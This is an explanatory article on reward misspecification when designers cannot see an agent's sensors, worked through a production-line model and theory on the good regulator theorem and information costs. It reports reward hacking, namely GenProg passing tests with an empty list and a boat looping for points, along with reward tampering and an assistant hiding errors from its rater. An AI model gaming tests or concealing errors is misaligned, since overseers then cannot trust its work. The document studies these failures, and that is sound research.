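# Reward misspecification when the designer cannot see what the agent senses, and the policies that ignore their inputs

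## The designer, the agent and the sensor

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward a designer sets for an agent and what the designer wants from it, large enough to change which behaviour is best. The agent may be a robot, a trained language model, an evolved program or a hired expert. The designer, which economists call the principal, may be an engineer, a company or an automatic training process. One version occurs when the designer does not know how good the agent's sensors are, what they report, or whether the agent uses them. The agent can then earn the most reward by doing the same thing whatever its sensors report, even though the designer wanted it to respond to them.

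When a written reward omits something the designer cares about, an agent that is good at collecting reward finds the gap. This idea is older than the version involving sensors. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, draws on a collection of around 60 cases and retells a classic one from the video game Coast Runners. The designers wanted a boat to finish a race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, but the best policy under that reward was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) concludes that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and should consider which situations the designer had in mind when writing it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger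 and Van Roy, 2026) presents a formal model of the same gap, in which the designer has a true reward function and the agent maximises a proxy that only approximates it.

Work on the sensor is spread over three fields that rarely use the same terms. Decision theory provides a measure of the value of an observation. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces that measure from the statistician David Blackwell's comparison of experiments through Lindley, who brought in Shannon's mutual information, to DeGroot, who extended it to arbitrary loss functions. Contract theory, the economics of paying people whose work the payer cannot watch, has a branch on "delegated expertise", in which a principal hires an agent to collect information. *Buying Opinions* (2022) credits Lambert (1986), Demski and Sappington (1987) and Osband (1989) with starting it. Most of the agents found to ignore their inputs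 come from machine learning.

### A machine that may stop the line

One example is a machine that watches a production line. The state, s, is whether the line has a fault at a given moment. The machine cannot see the state directly, but it receives an observation, o, from a sensor that either raises an alarm or stays quiet. It then takes an action, a, which is either to stop the line or to let it run. A needless stop reduces output, and running with a fault ruins goods.

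The observation channel is the set of probabilities linking the state to the observation:

P(o | s)

For the production line it comes down to two numbers, the chance of an alarm when there is a fault and the chance of an alarm when there is none. A policy is the rule that takes the machine from observations to actions:

π(a | o)

This is the probability of action a after observation o. "Stop on an alarm, otherwise run" is a policy, and so is "always run".

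The stated reward, R(s, a), is the number that the agent is in fact trained on or told to maximise. If p(s) is how often each state occurs, a policy earns on average

J(π) = Σ p(s) P(o | s) π(a | o) R(s, a)

with the sum running over every state, observation and action. The intended objective is what the designer wants, and it has its own function, U(s, a), which may exist only in the designer's head. Putting U in place of R gives the policy's true worth:

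J_U(π) = Σ p(s) P(o | s) π(a | o) U(s, a)

R is misspecified when the policy with the highest J is not the one with the highest J_U. Doubling every reward, or adding five to each, changes R but not which policy has the highest J, so neither change counts as misspecification.

A real line runs for months, and each reading bears on the next decision. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi, 2019) uses a model that fits this case closely, since it concerns the inspection and repair of structures that wear out. At each step the agent acts and receives a reward, the structure moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent gets a noisy reading. A policy in this setting maps the whole history of actions and readings to the next action. The agent can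 compress that history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every reading without losing anything relevant to the decision.

### What an observation is worth

The value of observation is the best expected reward with the observation minus the best expected reward without it:

V = E[ max over a of E[R(s, a) | o] ] − max over a of E[R(s, a)]

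In the term before the minus sign, the agent sees the reading and picks the best action for it, and the result is averaged over readings. In the term after the minus sign, the agent must choose one action before seeing the reading.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this difference to ask whether an explanation of a model's output could help anyone make a decision. In their example, a physician chooses whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while ordering no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. With probabilities estimated from two medical datasets, using the patient's data raised the best expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the best choice without the data earns. A physician who ignored the data could therefore still earn about four fifths of the attainable score, so a good score is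 weak evidence that the physician used the data.

V cannot be negative for an agent that chooses optimally, because such an agent can always ignore what it sees. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that act over many steps and describes it as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem. Andriotis and colleagues prove it for the whole working life of a structure, but warn that it does not necessarily hold for the locally optimal rules that engineers typically adopt. An agent that chooses suboptimally can therefore do worse with a sensor than without one.

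However, V can be exactly zero even when the sensor carries information. Suppose a loaded coin lands heads nine times in ten, and an informant who is right eight times in ten tells a gambler how it fell. When the informant says "tails", the probability of tails rises from 10% to about 31%, so the mutual information between report and coin (a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other) is above zero. But heads is still the better bet after either report. Betting on heads every time wins 90% of the time and following the informant wins 80%, so the report has no value for this decision.

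### Constant policies and degenerate ones

The gambler who always bets on heads follows a constant policy, meaning that π(a | o) is the same for every o. Constancy is a property of the policy alone, and a constant policy may be the right choice when the sensor provides little information or when one kind of error is much worse than another.

Here, a constant policy is called degenerate if responding to the observation would better serve the intended objective U. This problem typically arises when V is zero under the stated reward R but positive under U, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring its sensor but leaves the designer worse off.

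*Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2022) gives a numerical example. A television company hires a producer, who can pay for market research and then choose between two scripts. There is a 70% chance that the research will show that subscribers prefer shows with a woman in the lead. If they do, script A has an 80% chance of being a hit and script B has a 50% chance. If they don't, the chances are 40% and 30%. Script A costs the producer more to make. The company wants the producer to do the research, then make A if subscribers prefer a woman in the lead and B if they don't, perhaps for outreach or to keep subscribers.

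Now suppose the company pays a flat bonus for each hit. In the less favourable case, script A adds ten percentage points to the chance of a hit, so any bonus above ten times A's extra cost makes A the better choice there, as it already was in the other case. The research is still informative about whether the show will succeed, but it is worth nothing to a producer on this contract, who skips it and makes A every time. That policy is constant and, given what the company wanted, degenerate, even though the bonus was reasonable for a company that sells hits.

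*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by breeding variants and keeping those that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list whatever the input, and it passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

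"Constant" policies also include fixed sequences of actions, which can depend on the time t but not on the history of observations. For example, a machine might stop the line for a minute every hour, regardless of its sensor readings. Much ordinary maintenance also follows a fixed schedule. Andriotis and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies that respond to readings did significantly better than such schedules.

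Whether a policy counts as constant can depend on which input is meant. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous. The experimenters presented food and poison in strict alternation. The networks that evolved reversed whatever had last brought a reward, so they alternated correctly and indefinitely between eating and not eating while ignoring the item in front of them. They were constant with respect to the food but did use the reward signal. Randomising the order solved the problem.

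A constant policy also differs from what Marklund and colleagues call an uninformed policy, which is chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. The producer who always makes script A follows a constant policy but knows all the odds. In their model, uninformed behaviour is useless but benign. For example, a coding agent that does nothing leaves an energy grid running as well as before. A useless machine is less clearly harmless on the production line, where somebody may have sent the human inspector home because the machine was there.

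### Three things the designer may be unable to see

A designer who could copy U into R exactly would often not need to know anything about the sensor. A capable agent with free access to it would make the best use of it, since V is never negative. Actual rewards only approximate U, because people simplify them and tune them to produce the behaviour they expect, and what they expect depends partly on what they assume the agent sees.

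One such assumption concerns the sensor's accuracy, described by the channel P(o | s). The designer sets the penalties for needless stops and missed faults with some accuracy in mind. If the real sensor is worse, those penalties are miscalibrated. An alarm may then be too weak a sign of a fault to justify stopping, in which case the agent runs the machine through every alarm.

A factory may have tested its sensor thoroughly but keep no record of what it reported on each occasion. The designer then cannot tell a stop after a false alarm from a stop for no reason. A designer who wants to discourage careless stops can only punish all needless ones, including those where the machine responded correctly to a misleading reading. The designer could ask the agent what it saw, but the agent can name whichever reading suits it. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (2024) studies a principal in this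 position, who observes neither the signal nor its precision, receives only a report, and therefore has to give the agent a reason to report honestly.

The designer may also be unable to see whether the agent consulted the sensor or whether the reading changed what it did. Looking takes time, energy or money. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) treats learning as something contracts normally cannot cover, because neither side could prove how much effort the agent put in or what it concluded. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) starts from the same obstacle and has the principal work indirectly, through payments that depend on the action taken. When the designer cannot see whether the agent looked, the agent may shirk by skipping the reading and acting on its best guess. Even a reward that matches U for every state and action may not prevent this, because the agent spends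 the time, energy or money and the designer does not. Access logs help only partly, because they can show that the machine fetched the reading, but it may still have run the line regardless of the result.

### Ignoring an input and tampering with it

An agent that ignores its sensor leaves the channel P(o | s) unchanged, but its policy doesn't depend on what it observes. An agent that tampers changes the channel itself or the record of the reward. The production-line machine is ignoring its input if it never reads the alarm, but tampering if it cuts the alarm's wire. Krakovna and colleagues treat reward tampering as a separate challenge, and their extreme example is a system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value.

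Interference may also affect what the evaluator sees rather than what the agent senses. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a software assistant hides error messages from the person who rates its work. Interference is not always hostile. In an example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), an assistant restricts what a person sees of the available computers to learn which type she prefers, which helps it serve her better.

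An agent can tamper only if its actions can reach the sensor, the record or the evaluator. Ignoring inputs requires almost nothing of an agent, as GenProg's empty list shows. Sealing the sensor and protecting the reward record would stop an agent from tampering with them, but would not make it use its inputs.

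## How a misjudged sensor turns a reasonable reward into a constant policy

Suppose the production line has a fault with probability p = 0.05. The sensor gives the right reading with probability q, whether or not there is a fault. The designer intends a penalty of 10 for running with a fault, 1 for an unnecessary stop, and 0 for correct actions.

A machine that always runs pays 10 in one moment out of twenty, or 0.5 on average. A machine that always stops pays 0.95. A machine that obeys the sensor, stopping on an alarm and running otherwise, pays only when the sensor is wrong:

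(1 − q) × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.45 × (1 − q)

With q = 0.9, the loss with the sensor is 0.145. The lowest loss available without it is 0.5, so the value of observation is 0.355. An agent should therefore take a reading only if doing so adds no more than 0.355 to its loss.

The stated reward penalizes the machine by c for an unnecessary stop and by L for a missed fault, and these penalties may differ from the intended 1 and 10.

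### When it pays to follow the sensor

Out of 1,000 moments, about 50 have a fault. A sensor with q = 0.9 raises an alarm in 45 of them, and also in 95 of the 950 moments when the line is healthy. Stopping on every alarm therefore catches 45 faults but causes 95 unnecessary stops. The agent gains from stopping on alarms only if 95c is less than 45L, so c/L must be below 45/95, or about 0.474.

The sensor stays quiet in the other 860 moments, and 5 of those have a fault. Running through all of them costs 5L, while stopping in all of them costs 855c. Running is better only if c/L is above 5/855, or about 0.006. For any p, and any q above one half, following the sensor is best when

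(1 − q)p / (q(1 − p)) < c/L < qp / ((1 − q)(1 − p))

The lower limit on c/L is the odds of a fault when the sensor is quiet, and the upper limit is the odds of a fault after an alarm. The agent stops whenever the odds of a fault exceed c/L, so its policy is constant when c/L is outside these limits. It never runs if c/L is below the lower limit, and it never stops if c/L is above the upper limit.

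| Sensor accuracy q | Chance of a fault after an alarm | c/L at which following the sensor is best | Average intended cost of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% | 0.035 to 0.079 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0.013 to 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 0.006 to 0.474 | 0.145 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 0.0005 to 5.2 | 0.0145 |
| 1 | 100% | any positive ratio | 0 |

### A designer who overrates the sensor

Now suppose the designer believes that q is 0.99. The factory manager has complained about unnecessary stops, so the designer raises the penalty for them from 1 to 5 and leaves the penalty for a missed fault at 10. This raises c/L to 0.5, five times the intended ratio.

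By the designer's figures, the change is harmless because the agent should still follow the sensor. Under the new penalties, the average penalty would be 0.0525 for following the sensor and 0.5 for always running. Any ratio up to 5.2 would have produced the same behaviour.

But q is really 0.9. Under the stated penalties, following the sensor then gives an expected penalty of 0.525, while always running gives 0.5, so the agent runs through every alarm. Measured by the designer's intended costs, this is more than three times as bad as obeying the sensor. Over 1,000 moments, the factory suffers 50 missed faults, when it could have had 5 missed faults and 95 brief stops.

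An alarm raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 32%, and on average the readings remove about 40% of the uncertainty about the line (0.115 bits of mutual information out of 0.286 bits of entropy). With these penalties, however, the agent gains by stopping only if the chance of a fault is at least one in three. The 32% chance after an alarm falls just short of that, so the value of observation is zero under the stated reward. Under the intended costs it is 0.355.

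A designer can also make the opposite mistake. If the designer worries so much about missed faults that they set c/L to 0.003, an agent with a 99% accurate sensor still follows it, but an agent with a 90% accurate sensor shuts the line down permanently. By the intended costs, this is worse than never stopping (0.95 against 0.5), although a factory would presumably notice it much sooner.

For a given ratio r = c/L above the prior odds of a fault, the agent obeys alarms only if the sensor's accuracy exceeds

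r(1 − p) / (p + r(1 − p))

This threshold is about 0.655 at the intended ratio of 0.1 and about 0.905 at the stated ratio of 0.5. If the sensor's accuracy is between these figures, the agent doesn't stop for alarms that the designer wants it to stop for. At the stated ratio, lowering the accuracy from 91% to 90% changes the agent from stopping at every alarm to stopping at none.

This assumes that the agent learns with the sensor it actually has. If the factory trained the machine with a 99% accurate sensor, froze its policy and then let the sensor age, the machine would keep acting on alarms. Its policy would be out of date, but it wouldn't be constant.

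### Why a perfect sensor hides the mistake

With q = 1, an agent that follows the sensor avoids both kinds of error and incurs no penalty, while either constant policy sometimes incurs one. Any positive c and L therefore produce the right policy. Because the agent following that policy never incurs either penalty, its rewards are the same whether c/L is 0.1, 0.5 or 50. A designer who develops the reward in a simulator that gives the agent the true state of the line cannot learn from its trials whether the ratio is right, however many they run.

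Very good sensors cause nearly the same problem. The upper limit on c/L is (q/(1 − q))² times the lower limit, a factor of about 9,800 for a 99% accurate sensor, 81 for a 90% accurate one and 2.25 for a 60% accurate one. An observer therefore learns very little about the penalties behind an agent's behaviour by watching it follow a good sensor, but can narrow them down a lot by watching it follow a poor one. Tests that deliberately vary the sensor's quality use this difference.

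A designer could avoid the problem by setting c/L to 0.1, which gives the right policy at every accuracy. But few designers have figures like 10 and 1 to work from. They adjust the penalties until the machine does what they expect, and with a good sensor, almost any penalties will produce that behavior.

A more accurate sensor can make the agent serve the designer better or worse. In the example above, raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the agent start obeying alarms, and the intended cost falls from 0.5 to 0.0145. But suppose the designer had set c/L slightly too low, at 0.06. With a worthless sensor (q = 0.5), the agent would always run, at an intended cost of 0.5. With a 60% accurate sensor, it would stop on alarms, because 0.06 lies between 0.035 and 0.079, and the intended cost would rise to 0.58.

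*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports a similar result in experiments where trained agents maximised a proxy reward while the researchers also tracked the true one. In one experiment, the agent got its information from random testing of a population. When the researchers raised the testing rate, the agent earned about as much proxy reward as before and slightly less true reward. The effect was small, but it counts against the idea that better sensing will make up for a flawed reward.

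### When ignoring the sensor is the right choice

Suppose instead that the sensor is right only 60% of the time and that the stated penalties are the ones the designer intends. Out of 1,000 moments, it now raises 30 true alarms and 380 false ones. Stopping at every alarm would avoid 300 in penalties from the true alarms but add 380 from the false ones. The average penalty per moment is 0.58 for following the sensor and 0.5 for always running, so the machine should ignore its alarms, which is also what the designer should want.

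A low fault rate has the same effect even when the sensor is good. If only 1% of moments had a fault, the average penalty would be 0.109 for following a 90% accurate sensor and 0.1 for always running.

In all of these cases, someone watching the factory floor would see a machine that never stops. It may have a poor sensor and the right penalties, or a decent sensor and the wrong penalties. To tell which, the observer needs to know q, p and the intended costs, and cannot learn any of them from a longer recording of the machine's behaviour. If a missed fault shows up later in the ruined goods, the factory can at least estimate p.

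Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, has a closely related problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for nearly all the models of behaviour it uses, a wrong description of how the environment changes can lead to an inferred reward with different optimal policies from the true one. The paper adds that a nearly correct description will presumably give a similar reward. The theorem concerns the environment's dynamics, not the sensor, but the production line has the same structure. An observer who assumes q = 0.99 and sees a machine that never stops will conclude that its penalty for an unnecessary stop is at least five times its penalty for a missed fault. If q is really 0.6, the machine may well be using the intended penalties, under which a missed fault is ten times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

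### The objective decides what the agent needs from its input

In each of these cases, the agent only needs to learn from its sensor whether the chance of a fault is above or below c/(c + L). This threshold is 1/11 under the intended costs and 1/3 under the misspecified penalties. The best policy is constant exactly when every possible reading leaves the chance of a fault on the same side of the threshold.

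A constant policy is less likely when the sensor has more than two readings. Suppose that 40 of the 140 alarms are loud and 25 of those are genuine, while 100 are soft and 20 of those are genuine. The chance of a fault is then 62.5% after a loud alarm and 20% after a soft one. The agent stops on both with the threshold at 1/11, but only on loud alarms with the threshold at 1/3. Over 1,000 moments, the intended penalties total 265 for stopping only on loud alarms, compared with 145 for stopping on every alarm and 500 for never stopping. The wrong penalties still make the policy worse, but the agent now treats soft alarms like silence instead of ignoring the sensor altogether. This error is harder to spot because the machine still stops sometimes.

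The penalties determine which readings the agent must tell apart, if any. With the threshold at 1/11, it has to tell an alarm from silence. At 1/3, it has to tell a loud alarm from everything else, and above 62.5% it can ignore the sensor completely. This last case conflicts with the well-known claim that any successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. As people usually understand that claim, no machine could score as well as possible while ignoring its sensor.

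### The good regulator theorem

The claim comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a system in state S, a regulator that takes action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. In one of their illustrations, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S covers the bird's flight and the gun's dynamics, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

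Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, is as low as possible. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes takes one that leads to z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy. So if the entropy is already at its minimum, all the actions the regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes one definite action in each state, which makes R a function of S. They call such a regulator a model of the system.

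The proof is sound, but it falls far short of what the title claims. A function can send every state to the same action, so "always run" counts as a model by the theorem's standard. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes this point with a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator is a putter fixed at, say, 63 degrees. Its angle is a constant function of the hole's position, so by the same standard the putter models the hole.

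The theorem also assumes perfect sensing, meaning that the regulator's action can depend directly on the true state. This is the only condition under which a misjudged sensor can't matter.

Low entropy is also a strange definition of success. A machine that stops a production line whenever the line is healthy and runs it whenever there is a fault always takes the wrong action. If the outcomes are "right action" and "wrong action", the entropy is zero, so the machine counts as a perfect regulator. Thobani acknowledges the problem and relays a reviewer's charitable suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice. That may be true for room temperature, but it's less convincing for a production line.

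Even so, researchers in neuroscience, psychology and robotics have cited the theorem as proof that good control requires an internal model, and Thobani lists several. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for consciousness, accepts that effective regulation requires a model and objects only to what others infer from this. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), however, considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings, and the blog post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

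A later family of results from control theory, the internal model principle, sets a stricter standard by requiring different states of the outside world to correspond to different states of the controller. A controller that stays in one state while the world changes does not qualify. But this result depends partly on assuming that the outside world's starting state can be determined from the controller's states over time. A controller that ignores its input would violate that assumption, so the principle can't be used to show that a successful controller uses its input. Thobani argues that even this standard is too easy to meet, since a bicycle's suspension spring meets it by changing length with the height of the ground under the wheel.

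### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, repairs the theorem in two stages. He first lets the regulator see only an observation, which may be imperfect, and has it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then takes the same action after any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state, because it faces the same decision after both.

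A version of this holds for a regulator that minimises entropy with imperfect information. Mixing two outcome distributions never gives an entropy below the lower of their two entropies, so the regulator gains nothing by randomising between actions.

This improvement covers the production line but still permits constant policies. The agent has no reason to treat two readings differently if they imply the same chance of a fault, but it may also treat them the same if they imply different chances. The chance of a fault is 32% after an alarm and 0.6% after silence, yet the agent with the misspecified penalties does the same thing after both.

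In the second stage, Wentworth asks when a regulator really must keep a model. Here information arrives in two instalments. The regulator sees the first, stores something about it, sees the second, and then acts. The second instalment determines which decision it faces, or in his terms which "game" it is playing. Wentworth shows that the stored information must amount to the full set of probabilities over the system's states if four conditions hold:

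- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It has to carry information from the first instalment until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps no more than it needs.
- The possible games are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one game calls for different actions.

The last condition matters most here, and the line with loud and soft alarms shows how it works. Suppose the machine reads its sensor before it receives the day's penalties. If c/L is always 0.5, it needs to store only whether the alarm was loud. If c/L is always 0.1, it needs to store only whether there was an alarm at all. If either ratio might apply, it has to store which of the three readings occurred. If c/L is always 2, it doesn't need to store anything, because even a loud alarm gives odds of only 25 to 15.

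A designer who trains an agent on one fixed set of penalties therefore prepares it for only one game. The repaired theorem does not require the agent to keep more information from its inputs than it needs for that game, and in some games it does not need any.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, including ones that can't fully observe their surroundings. They start from a "good set" of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of combinations that the whole system never leaves once it enters. For each internal state of the agent, an outside observer can then list the environment states that might go with it and treat that list as the agent's beliefs. Virgo and colleagues prove that sensor input changes these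 lists in the same way it would change a consistent reasoner's beliefs.

Because the theorem covers everything, the model can be empty. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so only one "belief", which never changes. They contrast it with a detective, who rules out suspects as the clues come in. A machine wired to run the line regardless of what it senses is like the doorstop, and on this theorem it still has a model. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that such an interpretation need not be worth taking seriously, and they conclude, against Conant and Ashby, that designers of regulators don't always have to begin by building a model.

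### Broad tasks leave less room for ignoring the input

*General agents contain world models* (2025) supports Wentworth's emphasis on variety by showing that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent on many goals can recover an approximation of how its environment behaves. The approximation becomes more precise as the agent succeeds more often and at longer goals. A second theorem implies that this recovery is impossible for agents that are optimal only for immediate outcomes. The production-line machine, as described here, is such an agent, since it receives its penalty at once and then faces the same problem again.

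That paper's main theorem required an agent that could see the whole state and never acted at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both requirements, but describes a case where the conclusion could fail. If the agent's goals refer only to what it observes, and every state produces the same observation, the best policies don't depend on how the environment works, so nobody could learn this from them. This failure depends on the wording of the goal as well as the quality of the sensor.

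*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that perform well on average across a range of tasks. If such agents see only part of the state, they must have something like a memory of beliefs to achieve low average regret (a small shortfall from the best achievable performance). These results are useful because no trained system is exactly optimal. But the argument again depends on the range of tasks, so it does not apply to a machine that does one job at one fixed ratio of penalties.

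*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy, even for a single reward, contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions available in each. This is the information needed to pick out one policy from all the ways of assigning an action to every state. With two states and two actions, it is two bits.

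An observer can learn about the sensor even from a constant policy. Someone who knows that p is 0.05 and c/L is 0.5, and who learns that "always run" is optimal, can infer that the sensor is at most about 90.5% accurate. This works because the sensor's accuracy affected which policy training produced, even though the resulting machine ignores every alarm.

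## When looking is costly and nobody can check it

The machine that ran through its alarms could read its sensor without losing any reward. Suppose instead that each reading subtracts a fixed amount k from its reward. The machine should then read the sensor only if the value of observation is greater than k.

On the production line, with the intended penalties, the value of observation is 0.355 for a 90% accurate sensor and 0.21 for an 80% accurate one. If the penalty for taking a reading is 0.3, an agent with the better sensor takes readings, while an agent with the worse one never does and always runs the line. At that penalty, readings are worthwhile only if the sensor is more than about 86% accurate.

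If a reading really costs the factory 0.3, the second agent is right not to look. But suppose a reading costs only 0.02, and the designer set the charge at 0.3 to discourage pointless readings, thinking every machine had a 90% accurate sensor. An agent that read the 80% accurate sensor and acted on it would cost the factory 0.31 per moment, including the reading, while the blind agent costs it 0.5. The penalties for stops and faults are what the designer intends, so the charge alone makes the policy degenerate.

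In reinforcement learning, a designer can include the charge by deducting it from the reward each time the agent chooses to take a reading. This makes training harder, because the agent has to learn both to look and to respond to what it sees, and looking only lowers its reward until it responds. For example, an agent with the 90% accurate sensor might already run the line when there is no alarm but stop on only half of its alarms. Each reading then saves it about 0.18 on average, which is less than the charge of 0.3, and looking becomes worthwhile only once it stops on about 85% of its alarms. Training can therefore teach the agent to give up on the sensor before it has learned to use it, and once it stops looking, it gets no more practice with alarms. Setting the charge to zero at first and raising it later would avoid this.

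Charges can also produce a constant policy when the agent chooses how accurate a sensor to buy. On the production line, accuracy is worth nothing up to about 65.5%, and each percentage point above that is worth 0.0145. The agent buys a perfect sensor if each point above 50% costs slightly less than 0.01, and no sensor if each costs slightly more. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* discusses the general pattern, which economists call the Radner–Stiglitz nonconcavity, in which a small amount of costly information may never be worth acquiring. As a remedy, it suggests promising the agent free information later. A small purchase may then be worthwhile, because it could change the decision when combined with the free information.

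### Paying by the amount learned

A fixed charge assumes that the agent can only take the sensor or leave it. In models of rational inattention, which economists use for people with limited time to study a question, the agent chooses what to learn as well as how much. It can pick any observation channel it likes and pays

λ × I(s; a)

where I(s; a) is the mutual information between the state and the agent's action, and λ is the price per unit. The action appears in the formula because learning a distinction that doesn't affect the action would be a waste of money.

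Lindbeck and Weibull (2017), in *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation*, use this model for an investor who can put money into a risky project or earn a safe return. They credit the approach to Sims and the version they use to Matějka and McKay. The production line fits if stopping takes the place of investing. Compared with running, stopping gains 10 when there is a fault and loses 1 when there is none. Call this gain x. If the machine stops with overall probability π, the best it can do is to stop in each state with probability

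π e^(x/λ) / (π e^(x/λ) + 1 − π)

When λ is small, the exponentials differ greatly and the machine's behaviour depends strongly on the state. As λ grows, both exponentials approach 1 and the machine does nearly the same thing in every state.

The best π is the one that maximises the average of ln(π e^(x/λ) + 1 − π). That average is a concave function of π, so if it isn't rising at π = 0, it never rises, and the best choice is never to stop. Its slope at zero is the average of e^(x/λ) minus 1. Always running without learning anything is therefore optimal when

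0.95 e^(−1/λ) + 0.05 e^(10/λ) ≤ 1

This holds once λ reaches about 9.26 per nat, or 6.42 per bit.

| Price of information λ, per nat | Share of faults that the machine stops for | Share of healthy moments in which it stops | Average intended penalty, without the information cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 52% | 11% | 0.34 |
| 9 | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.49 |
| 9.26 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

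An agent with a fixed sensor switches from obeying every alarm to obeying none when the sensor's accuracy falls below a threshold. Here the response weakens gradually as the price rises. At a price of 9, the machine still responds to the state, but an observer would see it stop only about three times in 100 faults.

If the designer states a penalty of 5 for a needless stop instead of the intended 1, as in the earlier example, the price at which the agent stops learning falls from 9.26 to about 3.7. At a price of 5, the agent would catch about half the faults under the intended penalties, but under the stated ones it learns nothing and catches none.

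Lindbeck and Weibull call conditions "sour" when the best choice is to reject the project without looking and "sweet" when it is to invest without looking. In one of their examples, a project either doubles the investor's money or loses it all, the safe return is zero, and the information price is 0.5. The investor studies the project only if its chance of success is between about 12% and 88%. Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that sweet conditions may partly explain periods of apparently uncritical investment. An investor who buys without looking in such a period is following a constant policy that is right in the investor's own judgment.

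The cost formula is convenient, but it treats every distinction as equally hard to learn, whereas a real sensor can make some distinctions easily and others not at all. Lindbeck and Weibull point to a generalised version that allows for these differences. They also compare their results with a model in which the investor buys a noisy signal and chooses its precision, and find similar behaviour, at least in simple cases.

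### Hiring someone to look

Lindbeck and Weibull also consider an investor who hires a manager to study the project and decide. The investor can't see what the manager learned, or how much, so the contract can depend only on whether the manager invests and what the investment returns. They use "salary" to mean the manager's pay for not investing, and they assume that no payment can be negative.

The manager stops looking if the salary is too high or too low. Suppose the project is equally likely to succeed or fail, information costs the manager 0.5 per nat, and the manager gets 1 after a successful investment and nothing after a failed one. By Lindbeck and Weibull's conditions, if the salary is above about 0.72, the manager turns the project down without looking and collects the salary. If it is below about 0.28, the manager invests without looking, because investing means giving up only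 a small salary. The manager does research only if the salary is between these values.

Some common forms of pay fail this test. If the manager gets a salary plus an option to buy shares later at today's price, the manager loses nothing from a bad investment and can gain from a good one, so the manager always invests. The best contract with a manager who doesn't mind risk pays nothing at all after the worst outcome. The investor may even want to pay more than it takes to keep the manager from leaving, because a higher salary gives the manager more to lose. Lindbeck and Weibull conclude that hiring a manager is worthwhile only if the manager can learn much more cheaply than the investor.

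### Paying for a report

In other cases the designer still makes the decision and pays the agent only for a report. Suppose the factory replaces its sensor with an inspector, who can examine the line at a personal cost of 0.05 and report on it. The inspector's judgement is right either 90% or 80% of the time, and the factory doesn't know which. At either accuracy, looking is worth far more than 0.05 to the factory.

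A flat wage gives the inspector no reason to look, because the inspector gets it either way. A bonus for every moment without a fault doesn't work either, although it would make sense for a repair crew. Xia (2025) explains in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* that an expert who only gathers information cannot influence the state, so a bonus that depends on the state alone gives the expert no reason to learn about it. The inspector's pay has to depend on how the report compares with what happened.

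Paying a fixed amount for every correct report also fails, for the same reason that the gambler did better to ignore the informant. An inspector who always says "no fault" is right 95% of the time, more often than one who looks, so raising the payment gives inspectors no reason to look.

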